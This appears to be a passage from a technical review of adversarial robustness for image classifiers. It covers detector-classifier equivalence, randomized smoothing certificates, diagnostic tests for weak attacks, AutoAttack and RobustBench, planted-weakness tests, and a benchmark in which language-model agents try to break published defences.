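For example, suppose the detector labels a single pixel "negative" if its brightness is below 0.4 and "positive" if it is above 0.6, and rejects everything in between. For a negative pixel at 0.3, no change of up to 0.3 produces a wrong label, so the detector is robust there at ε = 0.3. If an attacker raises the pixel by 0.15 to 0.45, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0.30 to 0.60 and finds accepted values only below 0.4, so it correctly returns "negative". If the attacker instead raises the pixel by 0.25 to 0.55, the search runs from 0.40 to 0.70 and the only accepted values are labelled "positive", so the classifier returns the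 wrong label.

In the general proof, the search always finds an accepted picture, because the clean picture x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. The detector rejects every misclassified picture within ε of x, so the label must be right.

Tramèr took the idea from error-correcting codes. If you send each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

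The theorem also has a converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input whenever the classifier gives some picture within ε/2 of it a different label. Suppose the detector accepted a wrong label for a picture at distance ε from a clean picture x on which the classifier is robust. The point halfway between the two pictures is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier must give it the same wrong label, a contradiction. However, the detector also rejects clean pictures on which the classifier is not robust.

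Detection can therefore help, but it only about doubles the perturbation budget a defence can withstand. Tramèr gives 79% as the best accuracy under attack at 4/255 for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data. By the converse, that classifier can be turned into a slow detector that is 79% accurate at 8/255. The best comparable classifier in the DiffPure tests reached about 65% at that budget.

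### What published detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims of 14 published detectors. He added up each detector's false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors, and subtracted the total from 100%. He then compared the result with the best known classifier at half the distance. For 12 of the 14, the published results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, although none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Six of the detectors have appeared in earlier sections:

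| Detector | Dataset | ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (ℓ2) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 (ℓ∞) | at least 98% | 94% |
| Kernel density and dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (ℓ2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (ℓ2) | at least 67% | 54% |
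| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 76% | 30% |

The LID row uses detection rates against a fixed set of attacks, which Tramèr treats as estimates of the worst case. The result in that row would follow if those attacks had been close to the strongest possible, but it is so implausible that they very likely were not.

The check can flag an implausible claim, but it cannot show that a claim is true. *The Odds are Odd* passes because its claim of 66% is below the 79% that a known classifier already achieves, yet the 2020 audit reduced its detection rate to zero. A defence that passes still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

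### What the theorem leaves open

The new classifier may be impossible to run. With ε at 8 levels, the search covers 9 options for each of 3,072 values, and no known method is certain to find an accepted picture in reasonable time. The theorem shows that a robust detector could be turned into a robust but extremely slow classifier, so it doesn't rule out such a detector.

How surprising that would be depends on whether extra computing time can improve robustness. Tramèr thinks it probably can't with current methods, because the limiting factor seems to be data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training pictures and falls short only on new ones. The slow classifier uses no more training data than the detector did. But he acknowledges the question is open. For some artificial problems, researchers have proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that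 learning a robust classifier takes an infeasible amount of computation. A practical detector for those problems would not contradict these proofs.

Certified results closely match the factor of two. One classifier has a proven accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separate certified detector has 37% at 8/255. Doubling both budgets lowers these figures to 33% and 32%. Two pairs of numbers are weak evidence, and Tramèr notes that the comparison means less for certificates, since with unlimited computing time one can certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the perturbation budget.

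A purifier followed by a classifier is itself a classifier, so a designer can compare its claimed accuracy directly with that of an adversarially trained classifier at the same perturbation budget, without using the theorem.

### Are adversarial examples abnormal?

LID and PixelDefend both assume that adversarial examples are improbable and lie close to the surface of normal data but not on it. Ma and colleagues list this among the known properties of adversarial regions. If it were always true, a good enough model of normal pictures could find or repair every adversarial example. But Carlini and Wagner had already concluded, after testing ten detectors, that the properties people believed were intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

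Photographs are poorly suited to testing the premise because nobody knows exactly which pictures are normal. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) therefore built a dataset in which the normal points are known exactly. Each point has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to determine which sphere a point is on, and all points on the same sphere are equally probable.

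"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers to distinguish between two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million more. The paper then ran PGD, rescaling the point after each step to keep it on its own sphere. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. This is very close, since the nearest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

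These errors are exactly as probable as any other point on the sphere, so a perfect version of PixelCNN would give them a normal score and a perfect purifier would return them unchanged. By symmetry, an error's distances to the rest of the data follow the same distribution as those of any other point on its sphere, so LID measured on raw inputs would look normal too. The argument doesn't cover LID in a network's inner layers, where errors could still differ from other points.

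Gilmer and colleagues also proved that a classifier with any noticeable error rate on this dataset must have errors close to most points. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. An error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in 10 million only raises the limit to 0.23. The reason is that in high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Even if all the errors sat together in a cap around one pole, a cap that holds 1% of the surface would reach almost to the equator.

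The result doesn't show that errors on normal data are inevitable. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, suited to spheres, on the same 50 million points, and it learned a perfect boundary with no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, it had adversarial examples again. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that another method gives a nearly perfect classifier on the same data, even under attack and with a modest amount of training data. Photographs may also behave differently from spheres, although Athalye's group found misclassified digits among the outputs of Defense-GAN's own generator.

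### Perturbations that carry real information

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many perturbations imitate patterns that help to predict the label. Suppose that a faint pattern shifts every pixel value by 0.01 in one direction in cat pictures and by 0.01 in the other direction in dog pictures. Summed over 3,072 values, this pattern would predict the label very well, but an attacker with a budget of 0.031 per value can reverse it without any visible change. Formally, a feature f(x) is a number that the network computes from a picture x, and y is the label, +1 or −1. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly positive, and robust if that average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of each picture.

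They tested the idea by making a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly until an ordinary network gave it a chosen target label, then stored it under that label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled as a cat. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on the ordinary, correctly labelled test set. It was 63.3% accurate when the target labels were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

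A critic, Gabriel Goh, found that some of the 63.3% could come from robust features that leak into the new labels. The other version of the experiment avoids this by making the target depend on the true label. All dogs might be relabelled as cats, for example, so any visible dog feature that the network learned to associate with cats would mislead it on the test set. The network still reached 43.7% accuracy, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in normal pictures of the target class.

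This makes a purifier's task harder, since it can't treat all perturbations as noise. But adversarial pictures may still be abnormal as a whole. A picture with the shape of a dog and the faint patterns of a cat might be very rare, and a good enough model could notice the mismatch. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran, for example, constructed perturbations from which a new network could learn nothing useful.

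### Models that prefer foreign pictures

Even if adversarial pictures were always improbable, the defender would need a model that recognises improbable pictures. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained generative models on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers from SVHN. One model, Glow, gave the CIFAR-10 test pictures an average of 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where lower means more probable. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value makes a typical house number about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as probable under Glow as a typical CIFAR-10 picture. PixelCNN, the type of model used in PixelDefend, also rated the house numbers as more probable.

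Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect in Glow partly to the data's variance. A picture's probability under these models is evidently a poor guide to whether it resembles the training set. This is a problem for any defence that treats probable pictures as safe, such as adaptive PixelDefend. However, the experiment used no adversarial examples, and a test that also flagged unusually high probabilities might catch the house numbers. The joint attack by Uesato's group is more direct evidence, because it found adversarial examples that PixelCNN rated as more probable than the original photographs. A defence that removes only improbable pictures would not remove these examples.

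### Noise with a guarantee

Changing the input before classification can nevertheless come with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a new one, g. To classify a picture, g adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every value, many times over, and returns the label that f gives most often. Suppose f gives the top label to a share p_A of the noisy copies and no other label to more than p_B. Then no change with an ℓ2 distance below

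R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the output of g. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof works because the noise is much larger than the perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28, so the noisy copies of the original and of the attacked picture are mostly the same kinds of picture. Cohen and colleagues then ask which classifier would suffer most from the attacker's shift. The answer is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, where all the wrong answers lie on the side towards which the attacker moves. For that classifier, a shift of length d lowers the share of correct copies from p_A to

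Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ )

In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers the share from 90% to Φ(0.28), about 61%, still a majority. The share reaches 50% at a shift of 0.64. Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well. No larger radius can be proved from p_A and p_B alone.

The argument does not depend on gradients, computing power or the attacker's knowledge, so an adaptive attack cannot get around it. A certificate puts an upper limit on the adversarial risk. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures against ℓ2 changes below 0.5, so their classifier's adversarial risk at that budget is at most about 51%, apart from a small statistical error.

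### Putting a denoiser inside the proof

An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy pictures, so its p_A is low and the radius is small or zero. Cohen and colleagues addressed this by training f on noisy pictures. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier, which needs no retraining. The certificate still holds because the theorem makes no assumptions about f, so f can be a denoiser followed by a classifier. The method almost matched Cohen's certified accuracy when the designers had full access to the classifier, but did less well when they could only query it.

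*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model and reported the best certified ℓ2 accuracy of its time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The denoiser's task here is easier than in PixelDefend or DiffPure because it only has to help the classifier cope with random noise of a known size, not remove an adversarial perturbation. Anyone can check how well it does this by drawing samples. The noise and the vote provide the protection, so a poor denoiser makes the certified radius smaller but doesn't invalidate the proof.

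DiffPure also adds Gaussian noise first, so with a majority vote over its runs it is a smoothed classifier, and the theorem applies. But its σ is only about 0.17 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. If 90% of runs agree, the certified ℓ2 radius is about 0.22. Certifying a radius of 0.5 would require more than 99.8% of runs to agree. The theorem can't support DiffPure's claim at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because that budget allows ℓ2 distances of up to about ten times σ.

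### Limits of the certificates

The certified budgets are small, and larger ones cost accuracy. These are the best results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, so changing every value by one brightness level gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5. A certificate with radius 0.5 doesn't cover that change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that the noise usually used in smoothing certifies robustness only within an ℓ2 distance, and that researchers have tried other noise distributions for other kinds of limits on the perturbation. It also cites several negative results on smoothing.

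Certification is also slow. The defender must estimate p_A from samples, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per picture, which took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the provable radius is only about 4σ. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer samples, but g then has to abstain when the vote is close, and an attacker can push a picture towards a close vote.

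Diffusion models increase the computation needed for each sample. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* used 10,000 samples per ImageNet picture, each of which passes through a denoiser with 552 million weights and a classifier with 305 million. *DiffSmooth* (2023) tries to reduce the computation by running the slow denoiser less often and the faster classifier several times on each denoised image.

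*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that denoising in many steps is slow and accumulates errors, so the result can differ substantially from the clean image. These errors lower p_A and shrink the radius. *Beyond Classification* (2025) notes that the original work on diffusion denoisers tested only classification, and extends the evaluation to other tasks, attacks and noise levels.

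## Diagnostic tests and benchmarks for spotting a hidden weakness

Robustness certificates cover only small perturbation budgets, so the evidence for most defences is still a list of attacks that failed. Several tests that take little compute can show that those attacks were too weak to count as evidence.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues describe five results that should not occur when a gradient attack works properly.

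One sign of a hidden weakness is that a one-step attack, such as FGSM, succeeds more often than an iterative one, such as PGD. PGD can correct its course along the way, so it should find at least as many errors as FGSM. If it finds fewer, it has probably got stuck at a point where no small step helps.

A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, because an attacker with full access can always ignore it and run the black-box attack. Thermometer encoding failed this test. Its accuracy was 80% under its designers' white-box attack but 67% under adversarial examples transferred from another model. The white-box attack therefore missed an existing adversarial example for at least 13% of pictures. Athalye's group later brought accuracy down to 30%, so the comparison had exposed only about a quarter of the errors that the designers' attack had missed.

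In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) call comparing accuracy under white-box and black-box attacks the typical way to look for obfuscated gradients. They take high white-box accuracy with low black-box accuracy as a strong indication of the problem, and high white-box accuracy with fair black-box accuracy as a sign that part of the improvement is real. The second reading is risky because a weak black-box attack would also leave fair accuracy.

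An attack with no limit on the size of the change to the input should always succeed. The adaptive attack by Ma's group on the LID detector had no such limit and nearly always failed, which was enough to show that the attack's search was not working.

Random search should not find errors that a gradient attack misses. In the linear model from the first section, one FGSM step moves the score by 0.95. Random changes of the same size per pixel value typically move it by about 0.017, and the best of 100,000 moves it by about 0.07. A gradient attack that misses errors found by random search is therefore working very badly. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more random points, while Carlini and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 per image in their checklist.

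Finally, accuracy should fall clearly when the attacker's budget grows a lot, because every change allowed at 8 levels is also allowed at 16. PixelDefend's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack did not fall clearly with a much larger budget.

All five signs concern the attack. Any one of them shows that the reported accuracy is unreliable, but not how far below it the true accuracy is. The attack may still be weak even if none of them appears, and Athalye and colleagues say the list may not cover every case of masked gradients.

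### A defence that shows none of the signs

Many researchers have nevertheless treated the five signs as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that did so and present a counterexample from one of them.

The defence, parametric noise injection, adds fresh random noise inside the network each time it runs. It replaces a value v, such as one of the network's weights, with v + α·η. The noise η follows a bell curve whose width matches the spread of the values in v's layer, and the network learns the coefficient α during adversarial training. The paper that introduced the method reported none of the five signs.

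Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise, using adversarial training in both cases. They attacked each network with 10 steps of PGD and 5 restarts, then repeated the attack with each gradient averaged over 25 random draws, as in expectation over transformation (EOT). At a budget of 4/255, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
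|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12 | 50.94 | not needed |
| Noise on weights, one α per layer | 82.02 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
| Noise on weights, one α per channel | 82.54 | 60.38 | 42.62 |
| Noise on weights, one α per value | 79.76 | 63.40 | 48.00 |
| Noise on activations, one α per layer | 82.08 | 55.12 | 42.64 |
| Noise on activations, one α per channel | 81.92 | 55.92 | 43.34 |

Every version of the defence seems to add between 4 and 12 points under ordinary PGD, but does worse than the network without noise when the attack uses averaged gradients. The same reversal occurred at 2/255 and on a vision transformer trained on all 1,000 classes. A likely reason is that the noise also weakened the attack used in training, as the useless gradients of thermometer encoding did.

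The five signs did not reveal this because the noise only makes the gradient less accurate. A gradient from one random draw still points in a roughly useful direction, so PGD still beats FGSM and larger budgets still help. The attack is weaker than it should be at every budget, but the order of the results looks normal. The signs are much better for detecting a search that has failed than one that is merely inefficient.

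Popovic and colleagues rely on the original paper for most of the five checks instead of rerunning them on their own networks. Their table does show that PGD beat FGSM in every case. They recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but warn that even this may not catch everything.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designers also weaken their tests by choosing bad settings, such as too few steps or the wrong loss. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to take these choices out of the designer's hands. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and a picture counts as correctly classified only if all four fail on it:

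- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps, and when progress slows it halves them and continues from the best picture so far.
- A second run of Auto-PGD uses a different loss and aims at one wrong label after another.
- The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It treats the decision boundary as flat near the current picture and steps towards it, much as DeepFool does, while staying close to the original.
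- Square Attack, the score-based query attack from the section on restricted attackers, can work when gradients are useless.

The other loss is the difference-of-logits ratio,

−( z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y} ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z_y is the logit of the true label and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first belongs to the true label, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5. Cross-entropy would become useless, as it did against defensive distillation.

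RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It does not accept classifiers that use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each input, because such defences, unless they come with a proof, often only make gradient attacks harder. Those rules would exclude PixelDefend and DiffPure. AutoAttack also flags results that may be too high, and RobustBench invites adaptive attacks on its entries, especially the flagged ones.

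*Initial Query* reproduces a copy of the leaderboard with entries up to 2024. The highest accuracy under attack in that copy, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, is 71.07%, from a classifier that is 93.27% accurate on clean images. Newer entries may well have passed it. It and the runner-up, at 70.69%, both used 50 million synthetic images in training. The runner-up's paper is *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, so diffusion models seem to have been more useful for making training images than for purifying attacked ones.

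### Dummy classes and the limits of a fixed attack

A standard set of attacks makes defences easier to compare, but a defence can have a feature that none of those attacks accounts for. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows this with defences that add dummy classes.

A network with dummy classes has 20 logits for CIFAR-10's 10 labels, because each label has a dummy partner. Training teaches it to classify clean cat images as "cat" and adversarial ones as "dummy cat". At test time, the defence translates "dummy cat" back to "cat", so an attack that only moves an image from "cat" to "dummy cat" doesn't change the final label.

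AutoAttack's objective rewards exactly that. It tries to make

z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}

negative, and "dummy cat" counts as one of the other labels. Suppose the logits are 4 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". Lowering "cat" to 2.5 makes the expression −0.5, but the final answer is still "cat". To cause a real error, the attacker needs some other label's logit to exceed both of the cat logits.

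DAWA attacks both at once by maximising

α · CE(y) + (1 − α) · CE(dummy y)

where CE is the cross-entropy loss for the named label. The weight α is 1/(1 + e^(−c·d)), where d is the logit of the true label minus that of its dummy and c is a constant. If the true label is ahead, α is near 1 and the attack concentrates on lowering it. If the dummy is ahead, the attack concentrates on the dummy. Before computing the losses, Yu and colleagues also divide the logits by the gap between the two largest, which limits rounding errors.

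They tested three dummy-class defences, all based on a method called DUCAT combined with some form of adversarial training. AutoAttack took 4,900 steps, and the accuracies at 8/255 in per cent were:

| Training method and dataset | Clean | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 88.81 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 80.65 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
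| Consistency training, CIFAR-10 | 89.51 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
| PGD training, CIFAR-100 | 70.71 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |

DAWA beat AutoAttack's result against the first defence after three steps. A chart in the same paper gives somewhat different accuracies for that defence (56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer DAWA), but the gap between the two attacks is about as large. The defence's real accuracy is well below the 47% that the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group kept in the 2018 audit.

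AutoAttack fails here more because of its objective than because of its search methods. An evaluator could merge each label with its dummy by keeping the larger of the two logits, then run AutoAttack on the ten merged logits. Yu and colleagues argue that attacking the combined output is not enough, but they give no score for this test. In their closest experiment, they made α switch almost abruptly between 0 and 1, and the attack was weaker than with a smooth α.

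### Monitoring an attack while it runs

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) note that researchers can overestimate robustness even when they follow the published guidelines, and that it is unclear how much ensembles of attacks suffer from subtle failures of their own. They propose debugging attacks the way programmers debug software. They link four known kinds of failure to particular points in a gradient attack's search and add two that they say nobody had described before. These two affect many popular implementations and past evaluations.

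Their indicators are measurements taken while the attack runs, such as a check for vanished gradients. That check would have detected a problem when Song's group attacked PixelDefend through the unrolled purifier. An indicator also shows the researcher what to repair, which a low success rate alone does not.

Gradient measurements miss some hidden weaknesses, however. On a dummy-class network, the gradients can be usable and the loss can improve at every step while the attack moves towards a label that the defence maps back to the original class.

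### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

Another way to test an attack is to run it on a network that certainly has adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues had already advised designers to attack an undefended version of their model, other defences known to be broken and models built to be broken. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned the last suggestion into a standard procedure. For a classifier whose final layer is linear, it runs as follows for each clean picture x:

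1. Draw random pictures well inside the perturbation budget around x, and others exactly at its edge.
2. Run all of them through the defended network and record the activations just before the final layer.
3. Replace the final layer with a new one that has two labels, "inner" and "edge", and train it until it labels every one of these pictures correctly. If that is impossible, skip x.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from x.

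The new network labels x "inner" and the edge pictures "edge", so every edge picture is an adversarial example within the budget. An attack that finds no adversarial example has therefore missed one that exists. The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95.

The rounded pixel from the first section can illustrate the test, with x = 0.525, a budget of 0.031, inner points between 0.51 and 0.54, and one edge point at 0.494. Rounding down to the nearest 0.01 keeps the inner points in that range and moves the edge point to 0.49, so a new final layer can separate them with a threshold at 0.50. The slope is still zero, so PGD stays at 0.525 and fails the test. An attack that treats the rounding as the identity, as BPDA does, reaches 0.494 and passes.

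When a defence includes a detector, an attack has to pass two tests. In the regular test, the detector accepts all the planted pictures, so the attack has to find an undetected error. But the detector may rarely reject anything in this artificial problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass. The inverted test therefore plants pictures that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find one of those.

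Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, three of them detectors, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Earlier work had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann's group broke the other two after repairing the attacks.

One of the two defences, by Anindya Sarkar and colleagues, scored 0.04. Its evaluation code had let the batch normalisation statistics keep changing, so the network changed during the attack. Holding the statistics constant and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the score to 1.0 and cut accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence was a detector, but its designers had attacked only the classifier. Their attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests. A new attack that also imitated the internal features of a normal picture scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to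 below 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move pictures away from the label the network predicted instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this flaw because the planted network makes no mistakes on clean pictures. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, which means the test was too easy. The evaluator can make it harder by moving the new decision boundary closer to the edge pictures, and should always compare the attack's score with random search's.

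The evaluator also has to understand the defence to apply the test correctly. For example, a new final layer for a dummy-class defence would need dummy labels too, or the test would remove the feature that misled AutoAttack. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that some designs, such as classifiers based on generative models, may be hard or impossible to test this way.

All 13 evaluations in the study were already known to be flawed or were found to be, so the study provides little evidence of how often the test would reject a sound evaluation. Four of the improved attacks scored below 0.95 even though they had broken their defences. A low score is therefore a reason to distrust an attack that failed, but the test is unnecessary once an attack has produced adversarial examples.

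Zimmermann and colleagues compare a robustness claim to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without proving the theorem false. On this view, a robustness claim is unsupported if its evaluation fails the planted test, even if nobody has broken the defence yet.

### Asking AI agents to break defences

All these tests still require someone to build a better attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do it. An agent receives the defence's source code, a working version of the defended classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return an altered version of each image within the budget. The attack succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

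The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research code and 24 from a self-study course, which rewrote published defences to be easy to analyse. Carlini and Rando's group also built an agent that works in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model on real code in the first version of the paper, this many of the 51 real defences got through each stage:

| Stage | Defences |
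|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Find errors with FGSM | 13 |
| Succeed with an iterative attack | 11 |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Sixteen of the defences use an old version of the TensorFlow library, and no model broke any of them, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks. Without those 16, the success rate rises from 22% to 31%. But the models also had trouble designing the attacks. In one case the model replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented step that just added up the pixels. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that sent the iterative attack in the wrong direction, the model never found the right fix.

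The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher scores:

| Attacker | Exercise defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two single models score almost equally on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real defences. Exercise scores are therefore a poor guide to performance on research code. Opus 4 dates from 2025, so current agents can probably do better than these results.

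Even a perfect agent might not reach 100%. The leaderboard classifier with 71.07% accuracy under attack keeps far more than half of its clean accuracy, and if it is truly that robust, no attack can break it. A model might also have seen published attacks on some of the benchmark's defences during training. Carlini and Rando's group consider this a minor problem for now, because giving a model the attack paper hardly improved its success rate.

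In the first version, an agent's attempt to break one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, which is cheap enough for every designer to try before publication. A successful attack would save the designer from making a false claim, but a failed one would be very weak evidence that the defence is robust, because the agents failed to break many vulnerable defences.

### An order of work

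An evaluation should begin with a claim that others could refute. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031 when the attacker has full white-box access. They argue that even if a designer wants to keep something secret, the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries.

The designer then attacks the whole system, including every purifier, detector and final translation of labels, with an objective that is met only when the final answer is wrong. The attack must average gradients over any random step and use a substitute for any step without a useful gradient. AutoAttack is a good addition to this attack but can't replace it.

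An attack may fail because it has not converged. If it has converged, more steps, restarts and random draws should no longer lower the model's accuracy. The attack should also succeed when the perturbation budget is unlimited, outperform random search and adversarial examples transferred from other models, and find a planted weakness.

Every change to the defence requires a new adaptive attack, but Ma's group did not run one after adding batch normalisation. Athalye and colleagues compare the final attack to the test set in ordinary machine learning, which researchers use only after they finish adjusting the model.

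When several attacks have run, the designer should combine them picture by picture. Suppose two attacks each fool four out of ten pictures, and no picture appears in both groups. Either attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both leaves 20%. The correct figure is

average over pictures x of ( min over attacks a of s(a, x) )

where s is 1 if the defence still labels the picture correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. Reporting the lowest of the separate averages would give 60%.

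The last step is to release the code, trained weights and all the settings so that outsiders can attack the same system. When Athalye and colleagues wrote their audit, complete source code was available for four of the nine defences. Carlini and Rando's group selected 211 papers on defences with public code, but after a few hours' work on each, they could get the code for only 46 to run. Most of the failures were due to outdated libraries and missing instructions.
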